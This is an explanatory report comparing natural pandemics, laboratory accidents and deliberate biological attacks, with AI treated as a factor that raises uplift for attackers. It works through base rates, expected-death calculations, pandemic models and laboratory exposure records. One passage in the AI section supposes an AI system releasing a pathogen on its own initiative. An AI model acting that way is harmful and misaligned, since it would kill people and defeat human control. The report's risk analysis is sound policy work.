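# Natural pandemics, laboratory accidents, amateur attacks and AI assistance: how the biological risks compare

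## The sources of biological risk and how risk is measured

Biological risk, or biorisk, is the risk that a pathogen (a microbe or virus that causes disease) or a biological toxin will harm people, animals or the environment. The harm can arise naturally, as when a virus passes from a pig to a farmer; accidentally, as when a technician catches the infection she is studying; or deliberately, as when someone releases a pathogen to make strangers ill. The glossary of the World Health Organization's *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022) includes all three under biorisk. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) likewise writes in *About the UN BioRisk Working Group (UN-BRWG)* that biorisks "range from naturally occurring to deliberate events".

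In recent years, discussions of biological risk have come to include artificial intelligence, because systems that can explain biology and troubleshoot experiments might make some of these events more likely. Anyone dividing money between vaccines, laboratory inspections and AI safeguards needs to compare the dangers. The comparison requires a clear rule for classifying outbreaks and a common unit for measuring their harm.

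### What starts an outbreak

Outbreaks are easiest to sort by how they begin. In natural emergence, a pathogen passes to people from animals or the environment, with no research activity involved. Human activity can still contribute. In the World Bank chapter *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues trace nearly all modern pandemics to pathogens that jumped from animals to humans, often through hunting, the clearing of habitat or intensive livestock farming.

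A laboratory accident is an unintended infection or release from a place where people study, store or produce pathogens. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) includes hospital laboratories, mobile units and vaccine factories among these places and, in a broader sense, waste-handling areas and sites where staff collect environmental samples. In that broader sense, a scientist who catches a virus while sampling bats in a cave has had a laboratory accident.

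Definitions of an accident also vary. WHO's 2022 glossary defines an accident as an unintended occurrence that could result in harm, while the 2024 guidance requires actual harm or a loss, theft, release or similar breach. If a glove tears during work with a virus but nothing reaches the skin, the event is an accident under the 2022 definition and a "near miss" under the 2024 one. The choice of definition alone can substantially change the number of accidents counted per year.

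A deliberate attack is the intentional use of a pathogen or toxin to cause harm. Intent distinguishes it from an accident, so an employee who removes a sample from a laboratory to hurt people commits an attack, even if the same pathogen could have escaped by accident. Professionals use separate terms for the two risks. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), biosafety concerns accidental exposure or release from legitimate research, and biosecurity concerns deliberate or unauthorised acts.

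The source of some outbreaks is hard to establish. The best-known disputed cases are the 1977 influenza pandemic and COVID-19. In *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, another World Bank chapter, Williams, Lewis and colleagues point out that a small escape may go unnoticed, while a large one is hard to attribute because false accusations are easy to make and the people responsible have strong reasons to hide their part. The record is therefore skewed towards moderately severe events in countries that tend to be open about them.

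Many forecasters work around this by asking about a "human-caused epidemic", meaning one started by an accident or an attack, without separating the two. Another way is to count an outbreak of uncertain origin as a fraction of an event. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute about its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, explains that an outbreak to which experts gave a 30 percent chance of laboratory origin would count as 0.3 of an event.

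### Why AI is not a fourth source

AI belongs in the comparison as a factor that changes how likely or severe the other events are, because an attack by someone who consulted a chatbot is still an attack, and an accident in a laboratory that uses AI is still an accident. A paper in the Federation of American Scientists' report *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) calls AI a "force-multiplier". The report draws on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, who described two effects. General-purpose chatbots may spread biological know-how to more people (diffusion), and specialised design tools may increase what already capable people can do (amplification). AI can also reduce the toll of an outbreak, whatever its origin, by improving disease surveillance and speeding up vaccine development.

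Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of attack has a 0.1 percent chance of happening in a year without AI and a 0.3 percent chance with it. The total risk from that attack is then 0.3 percent, and AI accounts for 0.2 percentage points of it. Listing the two figures as separate risks and adding them would count some of the same attacks twice.

Williams suggests that some experts in the tournament may have been thinking of an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own initiative, which none of the questions about laboratory escapes or state and non-state weapons clearly covered. Under the sorting rule above, this would still be a deliberate attack, though the attacker would be an AI system rather than a person.

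### Who might carry out an attack

Attackers differ in skill, numbers and money. A low-skill actor, also called an amateur or a novice, is a person or very small group without professional laboratory training or institutional support. An insider is a trained person with legitimate access to pathogens or laboratories. Organised groups can pool people and funds, and states can also build dedicated facilities and sustain the work for years.

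*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, gives rough numbers for the tiers. The lowest tier is one to five people with no more than an undergraduate degree and a budget of $10,000 to $1 million. The next has the same size and budget, but its members hold relevant doctorates. Three tiers of larger groups follow, the highest being a world-class team that probably has state links and between $100 million and $10 billion to spend.

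Righetti's estimates cover "lone wolves", who make up the lowest two tiers. The term is defined by how many people take part and whom they answer to, regardless of how much they know, so the estimates are not limited to amateurs. It includes Bruce Ivins, the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and a clear example of an insider. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is excluded because more than five of its members worked on weapons.

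The categories "amateur" and "AI-enabled" can overlap, because the first describes a person and the second a tool. A novice with a chatbot is both, while a state laboratory with a protein-design program is only AI-enabled. Much of the public worry is about novices using AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The useful comparison is between the same amateurs with and without AI. Researchers call the difference uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the internet or other existing tools alone. Trials measuring uplift have given mixed results.

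Uplift depends on who receives it. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, but still to be held back by their lack of hands-on skill. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can combine it with people and equipment. States may gain least in relative terms because they start from a high level, though a small gain in a large programme could matter more in absolute terms.

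Developers often leave the imagined attacker vague when they assess a model before release, according to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. Zhang proposes that evaluators state in advance the attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might assist "moderately-resourced state programs". This sounds much like the earlier statements about novices but describes a completely different danger.

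### Frequency, toll and expected deaths

WHO's 2024 guidance defines risk as the combination of an incident's likelihood and the severity of its consequences. Estimates of likelihood usually start with a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened per year, or per laboratory per year, in a stated record. If ten laboratories have six accidents in total over twenty years, the base rate is 0.3 accidents per year, or 0.03 per laboratory per year. The per-laboratory rate is safer to use for forecasts. If the number of laboratories tripled, the yearly figure would rise to about 0.9 even if every laboratory were as careful as before.

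A base rate describes how often events have happened in the past. An annual probability is the chance that at least one event of a stated size happens in a given year. Its inverse is the return period, the average time between such events, so an annual probability of 2 percent means a return period of 50 years. Because this is an average, a "once in 50 years" event can happen twice in a decade.

To account for severity, analysts multiply the probability of an event in a given year by the number of people it would kill. The result, expected deaths per year, is the average yearly toll over many possible years, most of which have few deaths and a few of which have very many. Suppose one danger strikes every year and kills 1,000 people, while another strikes once a century on average and kills 10 million. The first has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. The second has an expected toll of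 1 percent of 10 million, or 100,000 deaths a year, so by this measure it is a hundred times worse even though it is a hundred times rarer.

The large event is also likely to be missing from recent records. With a 1 percent chance each year, the probability that it doesn't happen in twenty years is about 82 percent (0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times). A researcher with perfect records for twenty years would therefore have about a four in five chance of seeing only the danger that kills 1,000 people a year.

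The same reasoning converts an annual probability into one for a longer period. If p is the annual probability, then 1 - p is the chance of getting through one year safely, and (1 - p)^n is the chance of getting through n years. The chance of at least one event in n years is what remains:

1 - (1 - p)^n

For a once-a-century event, p is 0.01, so the chance of at least one in a hundred years is 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. More than a third of centuries would pass without one. The formula assumes that the risk stays constant and that each year is independent of the last. Madhav and colleagues use these assumptions for their own multi-year figures, but they think the risk of natural epidemics is probably rising, which would make the results too low.

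The same risk can sound negligible as an annual probability and alarming as a probability over many decades. Several teams in the 2022 tournament started from a historical base rate of 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year for a pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. Extended to 2100, that becomes roughly 20 to 24 percent.

The harm from epidemics is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total. Williams, Lewis and colleagues observe that the typical laboratory infection does not lead to a large epidemic and the typical bioterrorist attack kills no one. Nearly all the concern is about the exceptions, and there are few of those on record to learn from.

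A short record usually makes a heavy tail look lighter than it is. Madhav and colleagues show this with outbreaks that began in animals. They fitted a curve to the events of 1970 to 1995, then refitted it with data up to 2010 and up to 2020, and each time the tail grew longer and the average rose. They suspect this happened partly because the early sample was too small to include the worst outbreaks and partly because outbreaks became worse. Instead of relying on the historical record, they simulate 100,000 versions of "next year". This fills gaps in the record, but the results depend on the model's assumptions. They warn that uncertainty is greatest for the largest pandemics, which account for much of the expected harm.

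### Why published figures do not line up

Researchers have published many probabilities for biological disasters, but most are answers to different questions, so comparing them directly can mislead. Three works not yet named show the range. Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed biology and biosecurity experts and leading generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event* is an online forecasting question. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) is an economics paper that weighs the benefits of research against its dangers.

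| Work | Size of event | Causes included |
|---|---|---|
| Madhav and colleagues | Every size, as a curve | Natural emergence, selected viruses only |
| Righetti | Over 10,000 excess deaths within three years | Attacks by one to five people |
| Williams, Righetti and colleagues | Over 100,000 deaths | Accidents and attacks together |
| Williams, on the 2022 tournament | From 1,000 deaths to 10 percent of humanity, and extinction | Separate questions for different causes |
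| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Widespread disease in people, animals or plants | Accidents and attacks, engineered agents only |
| *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* | Over 1 percent, over 10 percent or all of humanity | Genetically engineered pandemics |

Estimates from two of these works can't be compared directly because they count different events. Righetti puts the present annual probability of a lone-wolf epidemic at 0.15 percent. The median expert in the 2025 survey put that of a human-caused epidemic, which also includes those caused by accidents, organised groups and states, at 0.3 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. This doesn't mean that lone wolves account for half of the human-caused risk, because Righetti's minimum death toll is a tenth of the survey's, and some of the epidemics in the 0.15 percent would be too small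 for the survey to include.

Comparing estimates that cover different time periods can mislead in the same way. Biosecurity experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 3 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, before 2100. Spread over the 78 years from 2022, that is about 0.04 percent a year, which is lower than 0.3 percent a year even though 3 percent looks ten times as large.

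An outbreak's death toll depends on how deaths are counted. For 2020 and 2021, governments reported 5.42 million deaths from COVID-19, while WHO estimated 14.8 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. The same outbreak can therefore fall below a death threshold on one count and well above it on the other.

Counts of past events depend on how events are defined and grouped. Williams, Lewis and colleagues ask whether several releases by one attacker on the same day are one event or many, and whether a letter containing razor blades and supposedly infected blood is an attack or only a threat. One of the historical rates they cite, 1.73 events a year, combines accidental and deliberate exposures, so it does not show which is more common.

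Converting some of these figures to expected deaths puts them on one scale. To do this, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* groups outcomes into bands and assigns each band a single death rate: 2 percent of humanity for pandemics that kill between 1 and 10 percent, 20 percent for those that kill between 10 and 100 percent, and 100 percent for extinction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annual probability is 0.1 percent for a pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of people, 0.02 percent for one that kills more than 10 percent, and 0.001 percent for extinction. Subtraction then gives a probability of 0.08 percent for a pandemic that kills between 1 and 10 percent of people, 0.019 percent for one that kills more than 10 percent but not everyone, and 0.001 percent for extinction. If the death rates in these three bands are 2, 20 and 100 percent, multiplying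 each by its probability and adding the results gives 0.0064 percent of humanity a year, or about 510,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. The two deadlier bands account for a fifth of the probability and three quarters of the expected deaths.

The result still depends on the choice of bands. In this scheme, a pandemic that kills less than 1 percent of humanity, about 80 million people, counts as having a death rate of zero, so an engineered pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 would add nothing to the total.

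## How often natural pandemics happen and how many they kill

Natural outbreaks have left the longest record of any biological danger, but the worst pandemics are so rare that four centuries contain only a few. Two teams have therefore used models to estimate how often they happen. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) fitted a curve to the epidemics they found since 1600, and they expect a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 about once in 130 years. Madhav and colleagues built a computer model of how outbreaks start and grow and ran it many times, and they expect a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 once in 33 to 50 years.

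### Four centuries of epidemics

Marani and colleagues gathered records of 476 epidemics from histories of disease and fitted their curve to the 395 that occurred between 1600 and 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and drugs cut many of them short, which would hide how far the disease could have spread. They also left out diseases that are still active, such as AIDS and malaria, and merged outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time.

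To compare a plague in 1630 with influenza in 1918, they use a measure called intensity:

i = s / (d × S)

Here s is the number of deaths, d is how long the epidemic lasted in years, and S is the world's population when it began. The 1918 influenza killed about 32 million people by the estimate they prefer, or 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year. In a world of 8 billion, the same intensity would mean about 46 million deaths a year. COVID-19 had an intensity of 0.33, based on the 3.5 million deaths that governments reported in its first 72 weeks. Dividing by duration gives more weight to diseases that kill quickly, so a disease that killed 40 million people over 40 years would rank below COVID-19.

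The team had both a death toll and a duration for 182 epidemics. They fitted these with a generalized Pareto distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme events such as floods. It gives the chance that an epidemic, once it has begun, reaches an intensity of at least i:

H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.40)

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics that exceed the lowest intensity the curve covers, which today would be about 8,000 deaths a year. The curve falls slowly for severe epidemics, so one that is ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. Setting i to 5.7 gives 0.0035, so roughly one epidemic in 285 should be as bad as the 1918 influenza.

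The annual probability also depends on how many epidemics begin in a year. If n begin, the chance that at least one reaches intensity i is 1 − (1 − H(i))^n. The chance of an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 flu is 0.35 percent in a year with one epidemic and about 4 percent in a year with twelve, the most the team found in any year. Marani and colleagues assume that the curve has kept the same shape since 1600 but let n vary, averaging the result over 20-year periods. Letting n vary makes a large difference because the frequency of epidemics varied ninefold over the record.

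The annual probability of an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza has ranged from 0.11 to 0.89 percent since 1600, and was 0.55 percent around the time that pandemic struck. At the 2000–2019 rate of new epidemics, the probability is 0.11 percent, or one such epidemic in about 880 years (95 percent confidence interval, 730 to 1,081 years). A conventional calculation that assumes a constant rate gives one in 235 years, which would overstate the present risk almost fourfold.

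Much higher probabilities are still in circulation, from the version of the paper that Marani and colleagues first published in August 2021. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (March 2023) more than doubled most of the return periods.

| Estimate | As published in 2021 | As corrected in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of a 1918-like epidemic, range since 1600 | 0.27–1.9% | 0.11–0.89% |
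| Return period of a 1918-like epidemic, around 1918 | 91 years | 181 years |
| The same, at the present rate | 400 years | about 880 years |
| The same, if new diseases emerge three times as often | 127 years | 292 years |
| Return period of an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 | 59 years | 129 years |
| Return period of one eight times as intense as COVID-19 | 209 years | 523 years |

Press accounts added to the confusion. Gizmodo put the chance of a COVID-like event at about 2 percent a year, a fair rounding of the original estimate of once in 59 years, but the corrected figure is 0.8 percent. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* applied the 59-year estimate to a future in which new diseases emerge three times as often, but the researchers had calculated it from the present rate.

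Another popular figure, a 38 percent chance of living through a pandemic similar to COVID-19, is misleading in two ways. The corrected paper gives 17 percent in its text but still has 38 percent in its summary box. Both figures are for a pandemic eight times as intense as COVID-19, the team's upper guess at how intense it might have been without lockdowns, contact tracing and quarantine. For a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 actually was, the corrected return period implies a chance of about 54 percent over a hundred years.

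### The death toll of COVID-19

Those calculations use reported deaths, which are far lower than the true toll. WHO estimates that there were 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, relative to each country's trend from 2015 to 2019. That is 2.7 times the number that governments reported. The gap was small in rich countries with good death registration and very large elsewhere. Excess deaths were 1.1 times reported deaths in the United States, 8.5 times in sub-Saharan Africa and 10 times in India.

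The estimate of 14.8 million deaths includes people who died because hospitals were full, as well as those killed by the virus. It also subtracts deaths that the pandemic prevented, such as those from traffic accidents during lockdowns. In a few countries, including Australia and Japan, the prevented deaths outnumbered the added ones. Madhav and colleagues think 11 to 12 million deaths directly from COVID-19 would be consistent with WHO's work. These figures stop at the end of 2021, a year before China dropped its strict controls and deaths there rose sharply, so the toll of the whole pandemic is higher.

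Marani's estimate depends on how COVID-19 deaths are counted. Using excess deaths raises the pandemic's intensity from 0.33 to about 0.95, which makes it roughly a once-in-250-years event on the fitted curve. Excess deaths may allow a fairer comparison with 1918, since the figure for that pandemic is also a later estimate of everyone who died.

### Simulating next year 100,000 times

Madhav and colleagues use a different method, borrowed from insurers, who have to price earthquake policies before enough earthquakes have happened to show the risk. The technical annex to their chapter in the World Bank volume *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* (2025) describes the steps.

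The model first draws the number of outbreaks that begin in a simulated year. For influenza, the team fitted the gaps between past pandemics and got an average gap of about 30 years. For coronaviruses similar to the one that caused the 2003 SARS epidemic, they use a rate of about one event every nine years. The model then picks a starting place from maps of where animal viruses are likely to reach people, and draws the disease's properties, such as how contagious and lethal it is, from ranges based on past outbreaks.

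Each event begins with one infected person. Day by day, the model moves people between states such as susceptible, infectious, recovered and dead, in thousands of local populations linked by commuting and air travel. Governments respond after a delay that depends on how well prepared they are, and in some runs vaccines follow. The event ends when nobody is infected. One simulated outbreak starts in Canada and kills 12 million people, and another starts in Türkiye and kills 83 million. Both stay small for some time before growing quickly.

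The team repeats this for 100,000 versions of next year and ranks them by deaths. The thousandth worst has 68 million deaths, so the estimated chance of at least that many deaths next year is 1 percent.

| Deaths from respiratory pandemics | Chance in one year | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 6.3% | 48% | 80% |
| At least 10 million | 4.2% | 35% | 66% |
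| At least 25 million | 2.6% | 23% | 48% |
| At least 100 million | 0.6% | 5.8% | 14% |

Respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year across all the simulated years, about 1.6 million from influenza and 890,000 from coronaviruses. That is close to the 2.4 million people who die each year of ordinary infections of the lungs and airways. But in four simulated years out of five, respiratory pandemics kill no more than about 530 people, and in nine out of ten no more than about 1,400. Events that kill more than 50 million people make up 1.4 percent of all simulated events but account for 68 percent of the deaths. Years so deadly that they occur less than once in two centuries contribute 40 percent of the average.

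Viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Ebola and Marburg, add an average of 26,000 deaths a year, 72 percent of them in Africa. They kill a much larger share of patients than influenza does, but they usually spread only through direct contact, and their symptoms are easier to recognise. In the model, sub-Saharan Africa still has an 8 percent chance each year of an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people.

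Madhav and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound. They leave out mosquito-borne diseases such as Zika, bacteria, and undiscovered viruses, which included HIV until a few decades ago. They also stop counting deaths when the acute phase ends, even if the disease keeps killing people every winter.

### How well the estimates hold up

Marani's team ranks epidemics by deaths per year and Madhav's by total deaths, but the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 allow a rough comparison. The 32 million deaths in 1918 would be about 140 million in today's population. Madhav's curve gives a pandemic of that size an annual probability of about 0.35 percent, compared with Marani's 0.11 percent. For COVID-19, Madhav's curve gives 2 to 3 percent and Marani's estimate is 0.8 percent. The probabilities from Madhav's simulation are about three times Marani's in both cases, which is fairly close for two such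 different methods.

The annex itself gives the 1918 pandemic a far lower annual probability, less than 0.001 percent. This is probably an artefact of comparing historians' estimates of all deaths in 1918 with a second curve, which shows only the deaths that governments would report. The 2 to 3 percent for COVID-19 comes from the same curve. On the main curve, COVID-19's 11 to 12 million direct deaths correspond to about 4 percent.

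The average of 2.5 million is the most contested number. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that published an earlier version of the work, conceded in a commentary that it "may seem too high to many at first glance". *When models and reality clash* (2024), by the University of Leeds research group REPPARE, concludes that the model makes huge pandemics unrealistically frequent compared with the historical record and so greatly overestimates the average toll.

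Adjusted to today's population, the respiratory pandemics since 1921 killed about 20 million people, or some 190,000 a year. Excluding COVID-19, whose natural origin is disputed, would reduce that to roughly a quarter. The natural origin of the 1977 influenza is also disputed. The 1918 influenza killed between 20 and 100 million people, equivalent to between 87 and 433 million today, and including it raises the average to between 1 and 4.2 million a year. So 2.5 million a year is plausible if something like the 1918 influenza can happen again about once a century, and much too high if it can't.

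The record since 1900 gives REPPARE's criticism some support but is too short to settle the matter. At the model's estimate of 2.6 percent a year, there should have been about three pandemics in that time that killed at least 25 million people, and only the 1918 influenza was that large after adjusting for population. But if the model were right and the risk had been constant, there would still be about a one in six chance of seeing one or none. Outsiders also can't rerun the model, because its code and some of its data belong to Ginkgo Bioworks, the biotechnology company that has employed most of the team.

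Marani's estimate has a different weakness, the quality of old records. The team randomly raised or lowered every historical intensity by up to half, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that the curve hardly changed. This test accounts for errors in the recorded epidemics, but not for epidemics that chroniclers missed. Small outbreaks far from any archive are the most likely to be missing, which would make severe epidemics look like a larger share of the total than they were. Multiplying that inflated share by a modern count, which misses fewer small epidemics, would overstate the present risk.

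The old curve is probably also too pessimistic because it describes epidemics before antibiotics and mass vaccination. Doctors can now treat the bacterial pneumonia that often follows influenza. Madhav's simulations include vaccines and public health measures, but it is unclear how much difference these make. The team writes that the timing of interventions and vaccines strongly influences how many people become infected. Yet in the annex's table of sensitivity tests, the number of infections has a correlation of 0.41 with contagiousness, 0.002 with the timing of interventions and −0.05 with the start of vaccination, and the last two are statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the table is right, the model is a poor guide to how many lives a faster response could save.

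Air travel, by contrast, makes epidemics more intense, because when a disease spreads faster, the same number of deaths happen in less time. It also leaves less time to prepare. In 2003 one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten other people with SARS, six of whom then boarded international flights, and within days there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. No disease could spread that fast between 1600 and 1945. Marani and colleagues argue that the curve's shape doesn't depend on circumstances, because if it did, such different diseases over so long a period would not all fit it. That is a reasonable argument for the past, but it can't show that the curve still holds in an age of mass air travel.

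The next pandemic could also kill more people than any before it. The 2014 West African Ebola epidemic killed about 11,300 people, roughly 40 times as many as the deadliest earlier Ebola outbreak. A record that begins in 1600 also leaves out the fourteenth-century Black Death. Marani's curve has no upper limit, and its tail is so heavy that, taken literally, its average is infinite. It can therefore give the chance of a pandemic of a certain intensity, but not an expected number of deaths per year unless someone chooses where to cut it off. In remarks outside the paper, the researchers extended the curve as far as human extinction, which goes well beyond the data.

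Madhav's model produces a finite average, and its once-in-a-thousand-years toll is 220 million deaths. The toll of the largest pandemics is uncertain partly because it depends on how people would behave. Governments might save many lives by imposing controls that no country has tried before, or societies might collapse and many more people might die.

### Whether natural outbreaks are becoming more common

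Madhav and colleagues think epidemics are becoming more frequent and more severe, especially those that begin in animals, and they cite several studies that support this. A 2023 study found that the growth is exponential for one group of high-priority viruses. The suspected causes include deforestation, a warming climate, larger cities and growing demand for meat, which bring people closer to animals or to each other. Marani and colleagues take a similar view of the future. They cite research that found a large rise in new disease outbreaks between 1940 and 2000, and calculate that if the rate tripled again, an epidemic like that of 1918 would come once in 292 years.

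REPPARE disputes the trend. Health services have become much better at detecting outbreaks, so a rising count may partly reflect better testing. REPPARE argues that, after accounting for this, both the number of outbreaks and the deaths they cause may be stabilising or even falling. Madhav and colleagues accept that better diagnosis has changed the record, but point out that it could bias the average size of an outbreak either way. Better testing finds more small outbreaks, which lowers the average, and more of the cases in large ones, which raises it.

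In Marani's data, the present probability of a 1918-like epidemic is 0.11 percent, at the bottom of the range since 1600, because fewer epidemics of the kind the team counts now begin each year. The tripling comes from studies of much smaller outbreaks. It is quite possible that viruses are jumping from animals to people more often while a smaller share of them cause an epidemic, thanks to better sanitation and public health.

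The newest work has not resolved this. The 2025 chapter by Madhav and colleagues has the same headline figures as their 2023 version, and four of its seven authors wrote the study behind its claim of exponential growth. The case that animal viruses are reaching people more often looks fairly good, but the case that natural epidemics are killing more people over time looks weak, because one or two pandemics account for most of the deaths in any count.

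The 2025 version adds a test of how much the trend matters. If the risk stays constant, the chance of a pandemic that kills at least 25 million people within 25 years is 48 percent. It rises to 72 percent if the risk grows by 5 percent a year and drops to 40 percent if the risk shrinks by 2 percent a year. Over the next five years, the chance is 12 or 13 percent in all three cases.

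## How often laboratories have accidents and how rarely these spread

Laboratories in the United States reported 273 releases of dangerous pathogens and toxins in 2024, about five a week, and none made anyone ill. How worrying that figure is depends on what counts as a release, because people use words such as "accident", "release" and "leak" for four kinds of event, some far more common than others.

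An exposure is contact with a pathogen that could cause an infection, such as when a needle goes through a glove. An infection occurs when the worker catches the disease. An escape occurs when the pathogen leaves the building, perhaps in a worker's body or in waste water. An accident can start a pandemic only if it leads to sustained spread, in which people outside keep infecting one another.

### Exposures and infections in official records

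The American figure comes from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops, such as anthrax and Ebola virus. The program counts a release whenever a worker is exposed or a pathogen or toxin gets past the first layer of containment, for example by spilling on the floor beside a safety cabinet. Workers were exposed in 231 of the 273 releases, and 945 people received check-ups, monitoring or preventive drugs.

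Most of these reports can't be used to calculate a rate. The exceptions are the 83 reports from organisations registered to hold the agents. There were 230 such organisations, with 8,902 approved staff, so there was roughly one report for every three organisations, and the 69 people who received care were fewer than 1 percent of the staff. The other 190 reports came from unregistered laboratories, including hospital laboratories where a technician handles a patient's sample on an open bench and learns afterwards that it contained a dangerous microbe. No rate can be calculated for these because nobody knows how many technicians run that risk each year.

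Unregistered laboratories also account for 101 of the 115 additional reports between 2020 and 2024, when the annual total rose from 158 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2022) to 273. Starting from 2020 exaggerates the growth, because that was a low year. Records obtained by the campaign group Judicial Watch show 219 reports for 2019.

Few reported releases lead to an infection. American laboratories filed 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010, and 11 of these involved an infection, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. None of the infected people died or infected anyone else. If all 11 were among the roughly 10,600 people then approved to handle select agents, the rate was about 1.5 infections per 10,000 workers a year. In 2023 the Federal Select Agent Program received 215 reports, and one exposure led to illness.

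The programme also says that no laboratory worker has died from regulated work since it began in 2003. This evidently leaves out Malcolm Casadaban, a University of Chicago researcher who died of plague in 2009 after being infected in his laboratory. Doctors gave preventive antibiotics to 30 of his colleagues and 62 other contacts.

Canada's figures cover a wider range of pathogens, including common bacteria such as *Salmonella*, because any facility that handles human pathogens above the lowest risk group needs a licence and must report accidents. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents in 2024, or 67.5 per 1,000 licences. Of the 132 people involved, one had a confirmed infection and two had suspected ones.

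From 2016 to 2024, 1,058 people in Canada were exposed to pathogens or toxins in laboratories, and 36 of them (3.4 percent) had a confirmed or suspected infection or developed antibodies, according to *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026). That is about four such cases a year for some 1,000 licences. The reporting system doesn't record how many people work under each licence, so a rate per worker can't be calculated. Most of the illnesses were mild. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) lists 23 people with acute illness in the first seven years and no reports of chronic illness.

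The chance that an exposure leads to an infection could be higher or lower than 3.4 percent, because some exposures and infections are never counted. The route of exposure was unknown for 31 percent of the infected people but only 10 percent of the others, so many of the infected probably noticed nothing until they became ill. Missing the unnoticed exposures that did no harm makes the percentage too high, while missing infections mistaken for ordinary food poisoning or flu makes it too low.

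### What journals and news reports add

Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, as Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* points out. Anyone who wants a worldwide figure has to search journals, databases and the press.

The most widely used count, *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), lists 309 infections, eight of them fatal. Half the infections were with one type of *Salmonella*, and 109 came from a single American outbreak among microbiology students and laboratory staff in 38 states, which also reached children at home. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309, probably mainly because accidents there are more likely to be published.

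The total works out at about 14 infections a year worldwide, which can't be close to the truth if Canada, with half a percent of the world's population, records about four a year. A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), extended the period by only three years and found 712 infections, more than twice as many. Much of the increase probably comes from a wider search, since the number of usable reports rose from 94 to 250. When two researchers surveyed about 5,000 American laboratories directly in 1951, they learned of 1,342 infections and 39 deaths.

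Blacksell and colleagues also list 16 escapes, but they classify four as never having left the building. Five of the other 12 led to known human infections.

Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, searched only for incidents involving pathogens that could be used as weapons or that need similar safeguards. They found 71, including a few deliberate attacks and some exposures that infected nobody. Dividing by 41 years gives 1.73 a year, which is apparently where Williams, Lewis and colleagues got the rate they cite. The table has some errors (it classes smallpox as a bacterium), but missing incidents are a bigger problem. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of the 71.

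Manheim and Lewis call their list a lower bound. They expect that many events are missing because workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing money, and governments fear embarrassment. Many of the American cases from 2003 to 2006 are public only because a small group, the Sunshine Project, demanded the records from universities. The old US weapons programme had 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, but this number emerged only decades later, from medical files that are still closed.

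| Record | Denominator | Exposures | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2004–2010, most dangerous agents | About 10,600 approved workers, plus unregistered laboratories | 639 release reports | 11 |
| United States, 2024, most dangerous agents | 8,902 approved workers, plus unregistered laboratories | 231 reports | 0 |
| Canada, 2016–2024, nearly all human pathogens | 835 licences, rising to 1,052 | 1,058 people | 36, including suspected cases |
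| Blacksell and colleagues, world, 2000–2021 | None | Not counted | 309 |
| Manheim and Lewis, world, 1975–2016 | None | 71 incidents, with or without infection | Not separated |

### The confirmed escapes

In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox and died. She worked one floor above a laboratory that kept the virus. Smallpox was no longer circulating anywhere in the world, so the laboratory was the likely source, but she seems never to have entered it and no one knows for certain how the virus reached her.

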